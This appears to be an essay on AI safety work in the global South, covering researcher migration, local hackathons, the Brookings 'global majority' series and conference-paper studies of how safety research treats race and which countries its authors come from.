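Some people with posts in the global North still do part of their work in Africa. Cecil Abungu, for instance, divides his work between Cambridge and Kenya. Sumaya Nur Adan, who wrote with him in 2023, is a research affiliate at Oxford.

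Nobody seems to have counted how many trainees leave their home countries. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* has the largest set of placement figures, covering 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS in California and Talos in Brussels. About 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. That figure is preliminary and probably too high, because it comes from LinkedIn profiles for only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have changed fields have less reason to list an old fellowship. The analysis also doesn't report countries, so it can't show whether a fellow from Bogotá, for example, went home, stayed in London or had never moved.

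Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* gives two examples of the positions its Brazilian alumni found: one at GovAI, a British research centre, and one with SPAR, a programme in which beginners work with mentors online. After the South African camp, about two of the 24 participants helped with evaluations for the British government's AI safety institute through the group in Cape Town, so working for a foreign institution does not always require moving abroad.

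In 2023, Araújo described recently meeting people who had accepted the arguments for AI safety and left poorer countries to train on fellowships, but ended up in laboratories doing capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. He did not say how many people had done this, and he admitted that safety and capabilities research are often hard to tell apart. At one effective-altruism conference, he also had at least three conversations with people who wanted to build AI apps. These meetings made him take more seriously the possibility that recruitment does harm. He also thought that the most talented people might find opportunities abroad without help, in which case a programme that sends them there changes little.

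People have a reason to leave because AI safety work is concentrated in a few cities. *There should be more AI safety hubs* says that most of the field's talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. It proposes new centres, but draws its candidates from a map of technology workers in North America. Someone who wants to influence an AI laboratory will find colleagues, mentors and employers in the existing hubs that Santiago or Lagos cannot yet offer.

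In January 2026 a Latin American reader of the EA Forum asked whether people had to move to the United States to make a big difference. In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026) pointed out that many influential policy jobs require American citizenship. These jobs are the strongest reason to emigrate, but many emigrants cannot hold them, at least for years.

People who favour staying in their home countries argue that few others work on AI governance in poorer countries, so one competent person can have more influence there, and that national rules would offer some protection if international agreements collapsed. Staying also gives researchers knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a writer based in Nigeria complains that the field's canonical texts "were written in Oxford and Berkeley".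 The writer installs AI systems in poorly equipped health services and builds language tools for communities that most developers overlook. Someone working from Berkeley would see less of how those systems fail.

Apart Research's hackathon across the global South in June 2026 is modest evidence that beginners can do useful work without leaving their home countries. It drew 216 submissions. According to *Running the Bogotá Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Colombians sent in 17 and won all three prizes reserved for Latin America. In Bogotá, 33 people came on the first day and 25 handed in a report, most of them with no experience of safety research. But those who want to turn a weekend project into a career soon face the shortage of paid jobs that sends others abroad.

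### Five meanings of "safety"

Ideas can also reach the older centres without their authors moving there. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution in Washington began publishing essays on what "AI safety" should mean for the "global majority", a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) introduced six authors covering five regions and said that they would "deconstruct and reimagine" Western assumptions. She also wrote that debates about safety had given too much attention to speculative existential risks and too little to present harms, so the series opened with the distraction argument, whether or not the six authors agreed with it.

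Five of them spoke at an online event a week later. The transcript, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), shows that they had little in common.

| Speaker | Region | Institution | What "safety" should mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Chege | Africa | ILINA Program | Preventing harm to society from frontier AI, including current risks that could grow |
| Jam Kraprayoon | Southeast Asia | IAPS | Mainly national security, with cybercrime as the pressing case |
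| Maia Levy Daniel | Latin America | Trust and Safety Foundation | Duties on those responsible for AI, to minimise harm and protect human rights |
| Craig Ramlal | Caribbean | University of the West Indies | Well-being, rights and culture, with more local control of data and computing |
| Ben Kereopa-Yorke | Oceania | University of New South Wales | Controlling present damage, especially from AI's use of energy and water |

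Chege's definition would be familiar at a safety institute in London. She kept frontier AI at the centre and added the conditions that make its risks harder to handle in Africa, such as poverty, armed conflict and weak state institutions. Her essay was about openly released models, which African researchers can use to learn and to run their own tests, although companies decide what to release and who gets access. She suggested that Africans specialise in neglected kinds of model evaluation, so that foreign developers would need their expertise and Africans could bargain with it.

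Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher living in Brisbane, rejected the usual AI safety agenda. "They say AI safety is about controlling future systems," he told the audience. "We say AI safety is about controlling present damage." He calls the usual approach "silicon theology" in *AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025). He contrasts it with kaitiakitanga, a Māori principle of guardianship over resources and knowledge, and with the Aboriginal idea of Country, a living system that people must care for in return. He asks how anyone can align or control something whose basic nature they cannot specify.

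Many safety researchers would agree that the target is vague and say that is why the research is needed. Kereopa-Yorke's environmental evidence also fits the Pacific islands less closely than his language implies. He reports that AI facilities can use up to 6 per cent of a district's water at peak times, but he identifies no such facility on an island short of water. His electricity figures are global or Australian, and the global figure is that all data centres, not only those used for AI, account for 1 to 1.5 per cent of electricity consumption. The islands are more exposed to the effects of data centres' emissions than to their water use. They would still have a fair complaint, since they will lose land to a problem that others are making worse.

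He was less absolute in the discussion. He wanted people to hear the case for pausing generative AI but did not fully share it, and he welcomed Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. He also used the word "existential", for countries that let a foreign power control the AI through which their citizens see the world. He feared they might never recover, which is also a worry about losing control, though to another state rather than to a machine.

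Ramlal made a related argument for "digital compute security", meaning that a country should have reliable access to computing power, as it should to energy. In *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* (Ramlal, 2025), he adds that outsiders dominate data collection, which can weaken local sovereignty and cultural preservation. Kraprayoon was doubtful because national data centres take years to build, chips improve quickly, and American export controls might stop small countries from buying chips at all. He wondered whether AI could be more like a vaccine, which a few countries develop and everyone eventually uses. He conceded, though, that rich countries could have shared Covid vaccines faster and more fairly. Ramlal answered that most governments would not let another country process sensitive national data.

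Kraprayoon's own example of a present harm that frontier AI could worsen was the huge scam centres that criminal networks run in Myanmar and Cambodia, which could use AI to clone voices and automate phishing. He wanted the people who test models to learn how these criminals work, and he wanted safeguards that hold in Southeast Asian languages. Ee and Kraprayoon say in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* that the region is developing its own approaches even though others still leave it out of important discussions.

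Levy Daniel said that Latin America had no clear definition of AI safety and that Spanish had no perfect translation of the term. Most of the region's bills called for transparency or impact assessments without explaining how to carry them out. She wanted regional rules to focus particularly on public bodies that use foreign systems to automate decisions, because citizens often cannot opt out.

The speakers disagreed about how broad the subject should be, so they offered no single Southern definition to replace the Western one. Chege and Kraprayoon, who both worked for safety organisations, focused mainly on advanced AI, while Ramlal and Kereopa-Yorke wanted a much wider subject. Some of Okolo's proposals were more conventional than she had promised in her introduction. She recommended testing models on West African, Brazilian and Thai exams as well as the American bar exam. Such tests would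 show whether a model knows a local curriculum, but a model can pass an exam and still give dangerous advice.

After the event, Brookings' series *AI Safety and the Global Majority* continued with an article by Okolo, Abungu and Joanna Wiaterek about building capacity in Africa, and a later event on Southeast Asia. Kraprayoon had said that officials in his region feared missing the AI boom more than they feared AI itself. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) addressed that fear in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, arguing that spending on safety supports innovation and long-term development. Jared Perlo works for CeSIA in Paris and Adan is affiliated with Oxford, so this is not a clear case of an argument moving from South to North either.

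These regions now have a limited role in official reports. The advisory panel for Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes people nominated by Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya and Mexico, but the panel gave only technical feedback.

### What the conferences publish

Conference papers are one place to check whether arguments like those in the Brookings series are changing research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) looked there for research on harm to Black people. Mírian Silva works in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and Serena Oduro in New York. Their framework comes from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as standing for all humanity. The study draws on people and ideas from outside the usual centres to judge what those centres produce.

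They analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, covering 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four groups: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, and everything else. A second model then rechecked the 8,374 safety and ethics candidates and removed those in which the concern was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model also recorded each paper's methods, whether it mentioned harm to people, and how it treated race.

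The number of accepted safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking ethics papers, which numbered 1,213 that year. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

| Share of papers, 2020–2025 | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
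| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Study deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

The zero depends partly on how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They counted a paper as safety if it dealt with the misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems. They put studies of social bias in language models under ethics, unless the main concern was the safety of frontier models. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide when a risk requires action. Most companies' safety frameworks set no threshold for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Under the much broader definition in the African Agenda, many of the ethics papers would have counted as safety.

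Silva and Oduro recognised this problem and added a check that did not depend on the two categories. Of 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This supports their claim that researchers treat racism as a matter of bias, though it reflects the words researchers use more than how much they care.

The labels seem fairly reliable. When a model from another company relabelled samples of the papers, its labels closely matched the originals on which papers named Black communities and matched fairly well on which mentioned social harm. They matched less well on whether safety or ethics was a paper's main concern. One author judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. But the study covers only titles and abstracts, so it misses discussions of race that appear later in a paper. It also misses phrases such as "dark-skinned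 patients" and leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. MiJaBench, the Brazilian test of how well models protect different minorities, came out in 2026, after the period studied.

Silva and Oduro's counts of conference abstracts cannot support their claim that the omission follows from the safety movement's intellectual roots, which they trace to eugenics. More than a third of the safety papers described no harm of any kind, and a paper about the inner workings of a neural network is unlikely to name any community. Few safety papers focused on catastrophe either, with only 28 mainly about controlling AI, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

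Their best evidence is that none of the 91 papers testing models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour gave race substantial attention, even though that category explicitly included biased outputs. Ethics researchers had already found that toxicity filters and alignment training can disadvantage speakers of African American English. A safety researcher can see that as a defect in a safety method without accepting any claim about eugenics.

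Silva and Oduro coded what papers were about, not where their authors came from, which is the main limit on what their study can show about influence. Their coding would pick up an American's paper on Black patients but miss a Kenyan's paper on interpretability. The results suggest that the wider meanings of "safety" proposed in Africa or the Caribbean had barely reached the leading conferences by 2025, but they don't show that Africans or Caribbean people had no part in the research.

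Ethics had not taken up much from the South either. Only 42 of its 4,226 papers, about 1 per cent, were mainly about the global South or decolonial perspectives. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), working mainly from Nepal, looked at who writes research on bias. Of the 692 papers they examined, 48.7 per cent had first authors in the United States. The American share was 58.3 per cent in general fairness research, which supplies many of the definitions and tests that other researchers use. India had 20 first-authored papers, the most of any country in the regions they considered underrepresented.

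Shrestha and colleagues worry that methods from so few places may fail elsewhere. Their counts make this plausible but cannot prove it. They measured inequality only among the 52 countries that produced at least one paper, which leaves out the many countries that produced none. Counts like these also normally assign papers to the country where the author works, so Gebru's papers count toward the United States, and a Kenyan who moves to Cambridge adds to Britain's total.
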